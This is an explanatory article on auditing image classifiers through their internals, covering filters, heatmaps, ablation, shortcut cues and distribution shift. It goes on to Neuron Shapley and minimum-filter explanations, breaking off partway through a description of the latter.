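# Using explanations to judge where a vision model will fail before it is deployed

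## What an explanation-based audit of a vision classifier is

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as 200 bird species, or "disease" and "no disease" for chest X-rays. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on labelled pictures and adjusts the weights so that the correct label gets a higher score. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set, which contains labelled pictures kept out of training. Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so a classifier can score well on them and still do badly in use.

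An explanation-based audit is one proposed remedy. Before release, an auditor examines the inside of the network as well as its test scores, works out which visual properties its predictions depend on, and infers where it is likely to fail. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) compares a network with an aeroplane, whose wings and wheels have clear roles because people built it part by part. Training produces a network all at once and leaves no description of what the parts do, so the auditor has to reconstruct one.

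### From a picture to a predicted class

Much of the work on such audits concerns convolutional neural networks. These networks take a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer contains a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights that each detect a pattern. *An Extensive Study of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how the network slides each filter across the height and width of the picture. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where that patch of the picture resembles the filter's pattern. A further operation typically replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, and the activations at all positions make up the filter's activation map.

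The second layer applies its own filters to the maps from the first, the third to the maps from the second, and so on. Filters in early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and filters in late layers respond to complex combinations of them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a widely used network with 13 convolutional layers, and found most of its object detectors in the last few, so audits tend to start there. The final convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters, and no developer chose what any of them responds to.

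The classifier still has to turn hundreds of maps into one answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set out a simple arrangement that many later audits rely on. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$ in the last convolutional layer. Global average pooling reduces each map to a single number $F_k$, the average of its activations over all positions. (Zhou and colleagues write a sum in place of the average, which changes only the scale.) For every class $c$ and every filter $k$ the network has a weight $w_k^c$, positive if the filter's pattern counts towards the class and negative if it counts against. The class score is the weighted sum

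$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $P_c$. This value is a rescaled score that can be close to one even when the prediction is wrong, although people often read it as the classifier's confidence.

A toy network with three filters and two classes makes the arithmetic concrete. The numbers are invented, and the picture shows a red-winged blackbird.

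| What the filter responds to | Pooled activation $F_k$ | Weight for "red-winged blackbird" | Weight for "bronzed cowbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing patch | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Black plumage | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Red eye | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The blackbird score is 3×2 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 8 and the cowbird score is 3×0 + 2×1.5 + 0×3 = 3. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 99 per cent for the blackbird. A real classifier does the same sum with hundreds of filters, which have only index numbers instead of the descriptions in the first column of the table.

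Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and mix information between patches through an operation called attention. The nearest thing to a convolutional filter is a neuron, one entry in those lists, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Convolutional filters have this problem too; *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes it as worse in transformers. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of "features" drawn from a large stock, with only a few active at any one time. In a common version, it computes a strength for every feature, keeps the $k$ strongest, sets the rest to zero, and is trained to rebuild the original activations from what remains. If the training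 goes well, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) lists object parts, textures and attributes among the things researchers hope to recover this way. An auditor can then treat a feature much like a filter, by collecting the pictures that activate it, switching it off, and tracing its influence on the class scores.

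### What counts as an explanation

In this field, an explanation is any account of what a model's prediction depends on. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates local explanations, which cover one picture, from global ones, which cover the whole model, and places explanations of a class or concept in between. The distinction matters for an audit because the auditor usually starts from individual pictures and wants to draw conclusions about pictures that nobody has taken yet.

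The most familiar kind is the heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which marks the parts of a picture that supposedly drove the prediction. In the arrangement of Zhou and colleagues it falls out of the weights already in the network. The value at each position is

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

and adding these values over all positions gives the class score, up to the scale factor from pooling. For the toy picture the blackbird heatmap would be brightest on the wing. A viewer would still not know whether the colour of the patch, its shape or its edge had mattered. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, puts the limitation in terms of "where" and "what": a heatmap locates the evidence without identifying it.

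An explanation can also list the critical filters inside the network. A filter is critical if removing or changing it alters a prediction, or the accuracy on a class, far more than doing the same to a typical filter. The standard check is ablation, which means setting the filter's output to zero and running the rest of the network as before. Ablating the red-patch filter in the toy network lowers the blackbird score from 8 to 2, below the cowbird's 3, so the prediction flips. Ablating the plumage filter lowers the blackbird score to 6 and the cowbird score to 0, so the prediction stays the same. Both filters were strongly active on this picture, but only the red-patch filter was critical. Wan and colleagues class most heatmap methods as evidence of association and manipulations such as ablation as intervention, which is more direct evidence of what causes the prediction.

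"Filter 295 is critical" means nothing to a person until someone has established what filter 295 responds to. This can be described with a named concept, which is a visual property that people can put a name to, such as "red wing patch" or "tree branches". A single filter or a group of filters may respond to a concept. Naming what they respond to is a separate inference that can go wrong in its own ways, and the toy table omits this step because the names are already given.

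Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the classifier to give another answer. In the toy network, raising the red-eye activation from 0 to anything above 1.67 would change the answer from blackbird to cowbird. The change can be made to activations, as here, or to the picture itself. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the second approach, in which software generates altered pictures that lead to different predictions.

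*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science work, gives a reason to think people want explanations of roughly this form. It reports that most authors in the area take all why-questions to be contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than some Q, even if they never mention Q. The toy network shows why the unspoken Q matters. Black plumage adds 2 to the blackbird score and 3 to the cowbird score. Taken alone, it is evidence for a blackbird, but it favors cowbird over blackbird. An auditor who looks only at the evidence for the predicted class, blackbird, would wrongly conclude that black plumage helps explain why the network chose blackbird over cowbird.

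### Shortcuts, and the claim under test

Auditors most often look for shortcuts, or spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have no proper connection with the task. *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers* (Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor, 2025) gives the example of chest X-rays that carry doctors' pen marks. A network trained on them to detect lung disease may rely on the marks, and if the test X-rays carry marks too, its accuracy will look fine. Dreyer and colleagues call this by the field's nickname, the "Clever Hans" phenomenon, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

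Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the environment as well as on the network. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) defines spurious correlations as features that a model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased environment. Inspecting the network can in principle establish which features it relies on, but not how often they accompany the class in such an environment. Water behind a duck, for example, is a decent cue in a nature reserve and a poor one in a butcher's shop, so someone has to know where the classifier will be deployed.

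Tariq and colleagues make an unusually direct case for auditing by explanation in a paper published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2022 and posted as a preprint in January 2025. They propose a method that identifies the critical filters behind a prediction and shows what those filters respond to. They write that expert users, meaning people who already understand how such networks operate, "can make informed decisions regarding the model's weaknesses and trustworthiness" and can judge its overall performance in real-world scenarios.

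That statement combines several claims. To identify a weakness, a user has to recognise that the classifier depends on something it should not. To judge performance in the real world, the user also needs an idea of how often the weakness will matter and what else will differ from the test set. A person could do the first well and the second badly. Both claims are about people, so an accurate explanation does not establish them if its readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. "Informed" also needs a baseline, and the natural one is what the same experts would have concluded from the test scores and the misclassified pictures, without access to the filters.

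### The audit as a chain

An explanation-based audit takes six steps to get from a network's internals to a decision about whether to release it. The example here is the X-ray classifier with the pen marks.

1. Find the filters. The auditor identifies those on which predictions of "lung disease" depend.
2. Name their concepts. Looking at the X-rays that activate each critical filter most, and at the regions where it is active, the auditor concludes that one of them responds to pen strokes.
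3. Suspect a weakness. Ink is not a symptom, so the filter looks like a shortcut.
4. Test the suspicion. The auditor erases the marks from the X-rays of sick patients, draws marks on those of healthy ones, or ablates the filter, and checks whether the predictions change.
5. Forecast failures. If they do change, the classifier will probably miss disease at a hospital where doctors do not write on the films. The auditor estimates how often.
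6. Decide whether to release the classifier, restrict its use, repair it or test it further.

Actual audits do not always run in this order. Dreyer and colleagues start by listing which concepts would be valid for a class and which would be spurious, then check which parts of the network match either list, and then test the model's behaviour. A person inspects the parts that match neither list. *X-SYS* (2026) describes an interactive version of their tool in which a user can search a network for "watermark", inspect the matching components, and suppress them to see how a prediction changes. Such software helps with the middle of the chain. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* objects that most earlier work relies on people to spot spurious correlations, which does not scale, and offers an automatic search instead. The forecast and the decision still need information about where the model will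 be used, which an auditor cannot get from the network.

Each step builds on the result of the one before, so a mistake in any of them can make the conclusion wrong. Suppose the filter that seems to respond to pen strokes really responds to any thin bright line, including the tubes and wires attached to very sick patients. The auditor erases the ink, sees some predictions change, and concludes that the problem is understood. The forecast for the second hospital will then be wrong, because patients there have tubes as well. Or suppose the auditor has named the filter correctly, but erasing the ink leaves a smudge that changes the predictions. Even if the auditor identifies a weakness correctly and tests it well, the forecast can be wrong if the second hospital also uses a different X-ray machine. As a rough illustration, if each of the five steps before the decision were right 90 per cent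 of the time, and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 59 per cent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and an auditor can go back and correct some of them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Some errors are also easier to catch than others. The auditor will probably discard a false suspicion at the fourth step, when changing the picture doesn't change the prediction. But if the auditor misses a critical filter at the first step, or gives it a harmless name at the second, it is never tested. An audit that confirms no weakness is therefore hard to interpret, because the classifier may be sound or the auditor may have missed something.

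## Why test accuracy does not settle how a classifier will do in use

An explanation-based audit takes far more work than a test score, so it is worth doing only if the score leaves out something important. Treating accuracy as an average makes the gap visible. Divide the test pictures into groups, for example chest X-rays with pen marks and chest X-rays without them. Write $\pi_g$ for the share of pictures in group $g$ and $a_g$ for the classifier's accuracy on that group. The overall accuracy is

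$$A = \sum_g \pi_g a_g$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 98 per cent of the pictures that contain a shortcut cue and on 60 per cent of those that don't. If 95 per cent of the test pictures contain the cue, the classifier scores 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1 per cent. At a second hospital, where only half of the pictures contain it, the same classifier scores 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79 per cent. Its accuracy on each group is the same in both places, and only the share of pictures with the cue differs. Researchers call any such difference between the test pictures and the pictures a classifier is used on a distribution shift, and they call the 96.1 per cent the in-distribution accuracy because the test pictures come from the same source as the training data.

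Nobody could work out the 79 per cent accuracy at the second hospital from the 96.1 per cent test score alone, because many pairs of group accuracies produce that score. For example, a classifier that is right on every picture with the cue and only 22 per cent of the others would score 61 per cent at the second hospital. With the same test score, a classifier that is right on about 96 per cent of the pictures with the cue and all of the others would score 98 per cent there. A larger test set from the original source would measure the test accuracy more precisely but would barely narrow the range of possible results at the second hospital.

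One remedy is to score each group separately and report the lowest result, called the worst-group accuracy. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of cue and label, so the X-ray example has four groups: diseased with pen marks, diseased without, healthy with and healthy without. Computing this score requires someone to suspect the cue and record which pictures contain it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists cues from earlier research that are less obvious than pen marks, including image textures and clinical habits, and notes that models can also use a person's gender or race as a cue. Some groups may be missing from the training data, and a test set from the same source will probably lack them too, in which case the score won't measure how the model performs on them.

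The misclassified pictures can hint that a classifier relies on a cue. In the example, the classifier makes 19 mistakes on the 950 test pictures with the cue and 20 on the 50 without it, so pictures without the cue make up 5% of the test set but about half of the mistakes. A careful reviewer might notice this if the cue is a pen mark, but probably not if it is a slight difference in contrast between images from two X-ray machines.

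### Why training favours the cue

A second classifier that ignores the cue and is right on 93 per cent of each group would score 93 per cent at either hospital. That is 14 points higher than the first classifier's score at the second hospital. On the original test set, however, the first classifier scores higher, at 96.1 per cent, so a developer who chooses by test score will release the classifier with the shortcut.

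Training can also lead a classifier to rely on spurious cues. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyzes simple models mathematically and finds that learning a spurious cue can reduce error on in-distribution test data, because the cue is correlated with the proper evidence and so helps predict the label. In the paper's numerical experiments, cues that were easier to learn led to more reliance on the cue and lower test error.

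*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an extreme example in a simulation with two classes. Shape determines the correct label, and colour agrees with the label with probability $p$ in the training data and $1-p$ in the shifted test data. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.98, a model trained in the standard way approaches 99 per cent accuracy on the training data, while its accuracy on the shifted data falls to 14 per cent. A predictor that uses only shape stays near 85 per cent on both. Few real shifts reverse a cue so completely, but milder ones also reduce performance. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a detector to find buses and trucks, and strengthened the link between colour and category from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2 per cent, but the detector's score for trucks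 fell by 21 per cent on a test set without the colour bias.

The same conflict appears when developers try to remove a shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) further trained two small vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, on pictures with misleading cues. Their accuracy improved on pictures with kinds of misleading cue that were not in this training, but fell on ordinary pictures. A developer who checked only accuracy on ordinary pictures would have concluded that the repair had made the models worse.

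### Equal scores from different networks

In the example, the classifiers with and without the shortcut had different test scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a case in which the test score does not reveal the difference between networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on in-distribution test data. The network it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights, among other things.

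The paper distinguishes underspecification from the conflict described above. In one example of that conflict, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so a network that ignored the ink would have had lower test accuracy. Under underspecification, a network that uses the proper evidence gets the same test score as one that uses a shortcut, and nothing in the training procedure favors one over the other.

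To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on digitally corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements.

| Test pictures | Mean accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation, in points |
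|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The 50 networks scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores on pixelated ones were spread about 24 times as widely. Scores on ordinary pictures did little to predict which networks would do best on corrupted ones, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Pixelation still mattered much more than the seed. It lowered the average score by 56 points, and most of the networks were within a few points of each other afterwards.

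A medical experiment in the same paper is closer to what an auditor would face. The researchers trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting point, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, although the new-camera set had only 287 pictures. A closer comparison of two of the networks showed that their scores matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar camera types, but differed in how well they matched it for the new type.

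D'Amour and colleagues found that identical training procedures can produce networks with different shortcuts. If the developer retrains a network after an audit, an auditor therefore has to inspect the new one before release, even if the data and code are the same.

### Measurements at other hospitals

Recent results from medical imaging range from almost no loss in performance to a severe one. The table gives two results from *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on small experimental networks trained on chest X-rays and skin photographs, and four from *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies published between 2022 and 2025. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

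| Task | Result on the original source | Result on an outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (*NeuroPlast*) | accuracy 97.9% | accuracy 79.5% |
| Skin lesions (*NeuroPlast*) | accuracy 81.7% | accuracy 65.2% |
| COVID-19 and influenza on chest CT | AUC 0.91 | AUC 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer on MRI, commercial product | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.91 |
| Bone metastases on CT | accuracy 92.3% | accuracy 91.1% |
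| Multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.93 |

A large drop on outside data is not inevitable. The prostate tool, which has the CE mark required for sale in the European Union, found 95 per cent of significant cancers at outside sites, against 96 per cent originally. *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis*, another 2026 paper, reports modest losses of 2.0 to 3.4 points for X-rays, skin photographs and mammograms from outside collections. The multiple sclerosis network's AUC on outside data was 0.93 when the developers added artificial scans to its training data and 0.84 when they did not.

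The two *NeuroPlast* results show how much an overall accuracy figure can leave out. The X-ray network was trained on pictures of children in Guangzhou and then tested on outside pictures from a database compiled in Qatar and Bangladesh. In the outside pictures, it recognised 99.4 per cent of the pneumonia cases but only 59.4 per cent of the healthy patients. Its overall accuracy was 79.5 per cent because about half of the patients were ill. If one patient in ten had pneumonia, the same two group accuracies would give an overall accuracy of 63 per cent. The AUC was still 0.949, so the network usually ranked ill patients above healthy ones, and a different cut-off for calling a picture "pneumonia" might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

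The skin network found 45.2 per cent of melanomas in pictures from Vienna, where it was trained, and 18.6 per cent in pictures from Barcelona. Its test accuracy was 81.7 per cent, so a reader would not have guessed that it missed more than half of the melanomas even in the Vienna pictures.

The data a classifier receives in use can differ from its training data even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray network on two sets of patients from the same institution. The collection periods overlapped, from February 2020 to February 2021 for the first set and from March 2020 to January 2022 for the second. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which had also supplied the training data, and 0.67 on the second.

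Comparisons like these show the size of a drop but not its cause. An older study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), also examined the cause. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

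Zech and colleagues suspected that the pneumonia network was recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by where it was taken achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, so the images contained that information. When the researchers tested the pneumonia network on each hospital's patients separately, where knowing the hospital is no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

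They then built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent and varying only how the cases were divided. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network's score on its own test set improved, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the group formula, because the researchers changed the strength of the cue and kept the rest of the design fixed. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the pictures there showed pneumonia, and the researchers say they could not fully assess what else differed between the hospitals. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

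### Measurements on photographs

Accuracy can fall even when new test data is meant to match the old. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. With 10,000 new pictures, chance could account for about one point of each drop.

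The researchers concluded that small differences in how people had selected the pictures caused most of the drop. When they kept only the easiest of the new candidate pictures, the scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Developers had also spent years tuning classifiers on the old test set, but if that had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, and they tended to lose slightly less than older ones.

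*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in actual applications. They include tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras, and satellite images from different regions and years. It describes the data as a mixture of domains, much like the groups in the formula above. The shares of familiar domains can change, or the classifier can meet a domain that was absent from the training data. One satellite classifier identified land use correctly for 55.3 per cent of images from the Americas and 32.8 per cent of images from Africa, although it had trained on both.

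Standard training gave substantially lower accuracy under distribution shift on all ten WILDS datasets, but Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for that reason. They also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for driving in different locations. WILDS therefore shows that natural shifts can reduce accuracy, but not how often they do.

The ImageNet and WILDS figures are now out of date, and many current systems are vision-language models trained on enormous web datasets. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of these systems, finds that most benchmarks still use everyday photographs like those in the training data, and warns that accuracy may fall sharply on medical images, documents or unusual viewpoints. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested several such models on harder material, including pictures with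 misleading words written on them. Some of the models were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with text, that developers had hardened against deliberate attacks. These versions could be more vulnerable to the naturally occurring difficulties in the tests, so robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to another.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) alters each benchmark's pictures in 133 ways. It reports the largest drop in accuracy and the share of alterations that lower a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original score, because a mean over all the alterations can hide a few severe failures.

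### Accuracy on the line

Some of this evidence favours test scores. In the ImageNet experiment, the classifiers kept almost the same order on the new pictures as on the old ones, and a straight line predicted their new accuracy well:

$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times A_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models and a variety of shifts. After rescaling the accuracies to spread out values near 0 and 100 per cent, they found that a straight line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in shifted accuracy for the re-collected ImageNet pictures and 98.4 per cent for satellite images. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, the figure was 88 per cent among models first trained on ImageNet and 54 per cent among models trained from scratch. If this pattern held everywhere, a developer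 could pick the model with the best test score and expect it to be the best in use.

A developer would still need to find out how good the best model is. The line's position differs for each shift, and locating it takes labelled pictures from the new setting or a method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled ones. The pattern is also compatible with underspecification, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas the 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues all had nearly the same test score. Test accuracy can separate weak models from strong ones without telling the strong ones apart, and a developer close to release is usually choosing among strong ones.

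Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides in which the task is to detect tumours at a hospital that supplied no training data. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue. Among models with 95 per cent in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes real datasets where the models with the best test scores do worse under shift. In those cases, researchers who pick models by test score will discard the ones that do better under shift.

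Of the two classifiers from the start of this section, the one with the shortcut scores higher wherever more than about 87 per cent of pictures contain the cue. At a new hospital where the share is 90 per cent, it scores 94.2 per cent and the other scores 93, as test accuracy predicted. Where the share is 50 per cent, the order reverses, because its score falls to 79 per cent while the other's stays at 93. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in general terms in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line should disappear when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still display it. On their account, the classifiers in those benchmarks may well use shortcuts, and do well because the shortcuts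 still work on the new pictures.

A single benchmark can also contain both patterns. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays using four public collections, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used records of which models classified each X-ray correctly to search for the subset with the lowest correlation. They found a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77 per cent of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. They repeated the search on other benchmarks, this time for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

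| Task | Pictures from the new source | Largest subset with a reversed relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, fifth collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs, another dataset | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
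| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

To avoid finding a negative correlation merely by searching for one, the researchers chose the pictures with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the two sets came from different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the pictures that models most often got wrong, so the selected pictures were not simply the hardest ones.

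The result is easy to overstate. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.60 across 1,800 models shows a tendency, but it does not show that the model with the highest average accuracy does worst on new data, or how many more patients that model would misdiagnose than one with a lower score.

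The authors ran the same check on vision-language models that had received no training for these tasks. The correlations stayed positive even on the selected pictures, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The authors do not count this as robustness, because both sets of pictures may have been equally new to the models, or both may have been in their training data, as many of these datasets are public. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen questioned the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

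Finding such a subset requires labelled pictures from the new setting and hundreds or thousands of trained models, and it does not show which cue is responsible. For the chest X-rays, patient records showed that the subset contained more people with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. Most of the other datasets had no such records, and AI models asked to describe what the selected pictures had in common gave inconsistent answers. People may be unable to see some of the cues. In earlier work, networks predicted a patient's race from chest X-rays using features that nobody has yet identified.

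## Finding the filters a prediction depends on

Test scores, even when split by subgroup, do not identify the cue a classifier relies on. An auditor can look for the cue in the network's filters, but there are too many to study them all. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer alone, and Inception-v3 has 17,216 in total. The auditor therefore needs a way to rank them.

A filter can rank highly because the network does worse without it, which makes the filter necessary, or because it belongs to a small set of filters that can produce the prediction alone, which makes the set sufficient. Suppose the toy network from the first section had two identical filters for the red wing patch. Either would be enough for the network to predict "blackbird", so removing just one wouldn't change the prediction. An auditor who removed one filter at a time would conclude that neither was necessary,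 and one who looked for the smallest sufficient set would find only one of the two.

### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) ranks filters by how much the network's performance depends on them. It uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members, with the filters as the members and the network's accuracy as the earnings.

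Write $V(S)$ for the network's accuracy when only the filters in the set $S$ are working. To switch off the others, Ghorbani and Zou replace each one's output with its average over a set of pictures, so that it no longer carries information about the current picture. They leave all the weights as they were. If $N$ is the full set of $n$ filters, the Shapley value of filter $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

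The numerator is the accuracy gained by adding filter $i$ to a partly working network. The formula averages this gain over all sets of filters of the same size, then over all sizes. It is the only rule that gives zero to a filter that never changes the result, gives equal values to interchangeable filters, and adds a filter's values when two performance measures are added together.

The averaging matters when filters can substitute for each other. Suppose a network has two interchangeable filters, and its accuracy is 90 per cent when at least one works and 50 per cent when neither does. Removing either filter alone does not change the accuracy, so a test that removes one filter at a time scores both at zero. The Shapley formula also counts the case where the other filter is already off, and there adding the filter raises accuracy by 40 points. The average of 0 and 40 is 20, so each filter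 is credited with half of the 40-point gain.

Nobody can compute the formula exactly for Inception-v3, because it has $2^{17{,}216}$ possible sets of filters. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it by putting the filters in a random order, switching them off one after another, and recording how much accuracy falls at each step. A filter's average drop over many random orders approaches its Shapley value. They use two shortcuts to reduce the computation. Once accuracy falls below a set floor, they stop and count the remaining filters in that order as contributing nothing. They also keep a confidence interval for each filter, and take further measurements only for filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On a smaller network, the second shortcut cut the number of measurements to 8.7 per cent of what plain sampling needed, and the two rankings were almost identical. The Inception-v3 calculation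 still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

The network's accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74 to 38 per cent, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou ranked the filters on 25,000 pictures and measured these drops on another 25,000, so the ranking was not fitted to the test pictures.

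They then looked for filters that matter to a single class. They used recall, the share of a class's pictures that the network recognises, instead of overall accuracy, and excluded the fifth of the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 10 remaining filters for "carousel" reduced its recall to 20 per cent, and removing 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. When they chose the filters by neuron conductance, an earlier gradient-based method, recall fell to 64 and 40 per cent. For each class they used 25 pictures to choose the filters and another 25 to measure recall, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the methods is large.

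### Minimum correct and minimum incorrect filters

Shapley values describe a whole class or test set, while Tariq and colleagues aimed to explain individual predictions. For a given picture, their "minimum correct" filters are a small set that is enough to keep the predicted class. Their "minimum incorrect" filters are a small set whose higher activation would switch the prediction to another class the user chooses.

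They worked with a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 bird species. It uses the arrangement from the first section, with 512 pooled activations $F_k$ and class weights $w_k^c$. To find the filters, they trained a second, small network for each class they wanted to explain. For the minimum correct filters, this network works as follows.

1. The original network processes the picture up to the 512 pooled activations.
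2. An added dense layer turns these into 512 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the activations.
3. A sigmoid function squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and a threshold sets every value below 0.5 to zero. After training, the researchers round the remaining values up to 1. The result is a mask $m$, with a 1 for each filter to keep and a 0 for each filter to switch off.
4. The original final layer computes the class scores from the masked activations $m_k F_k$.

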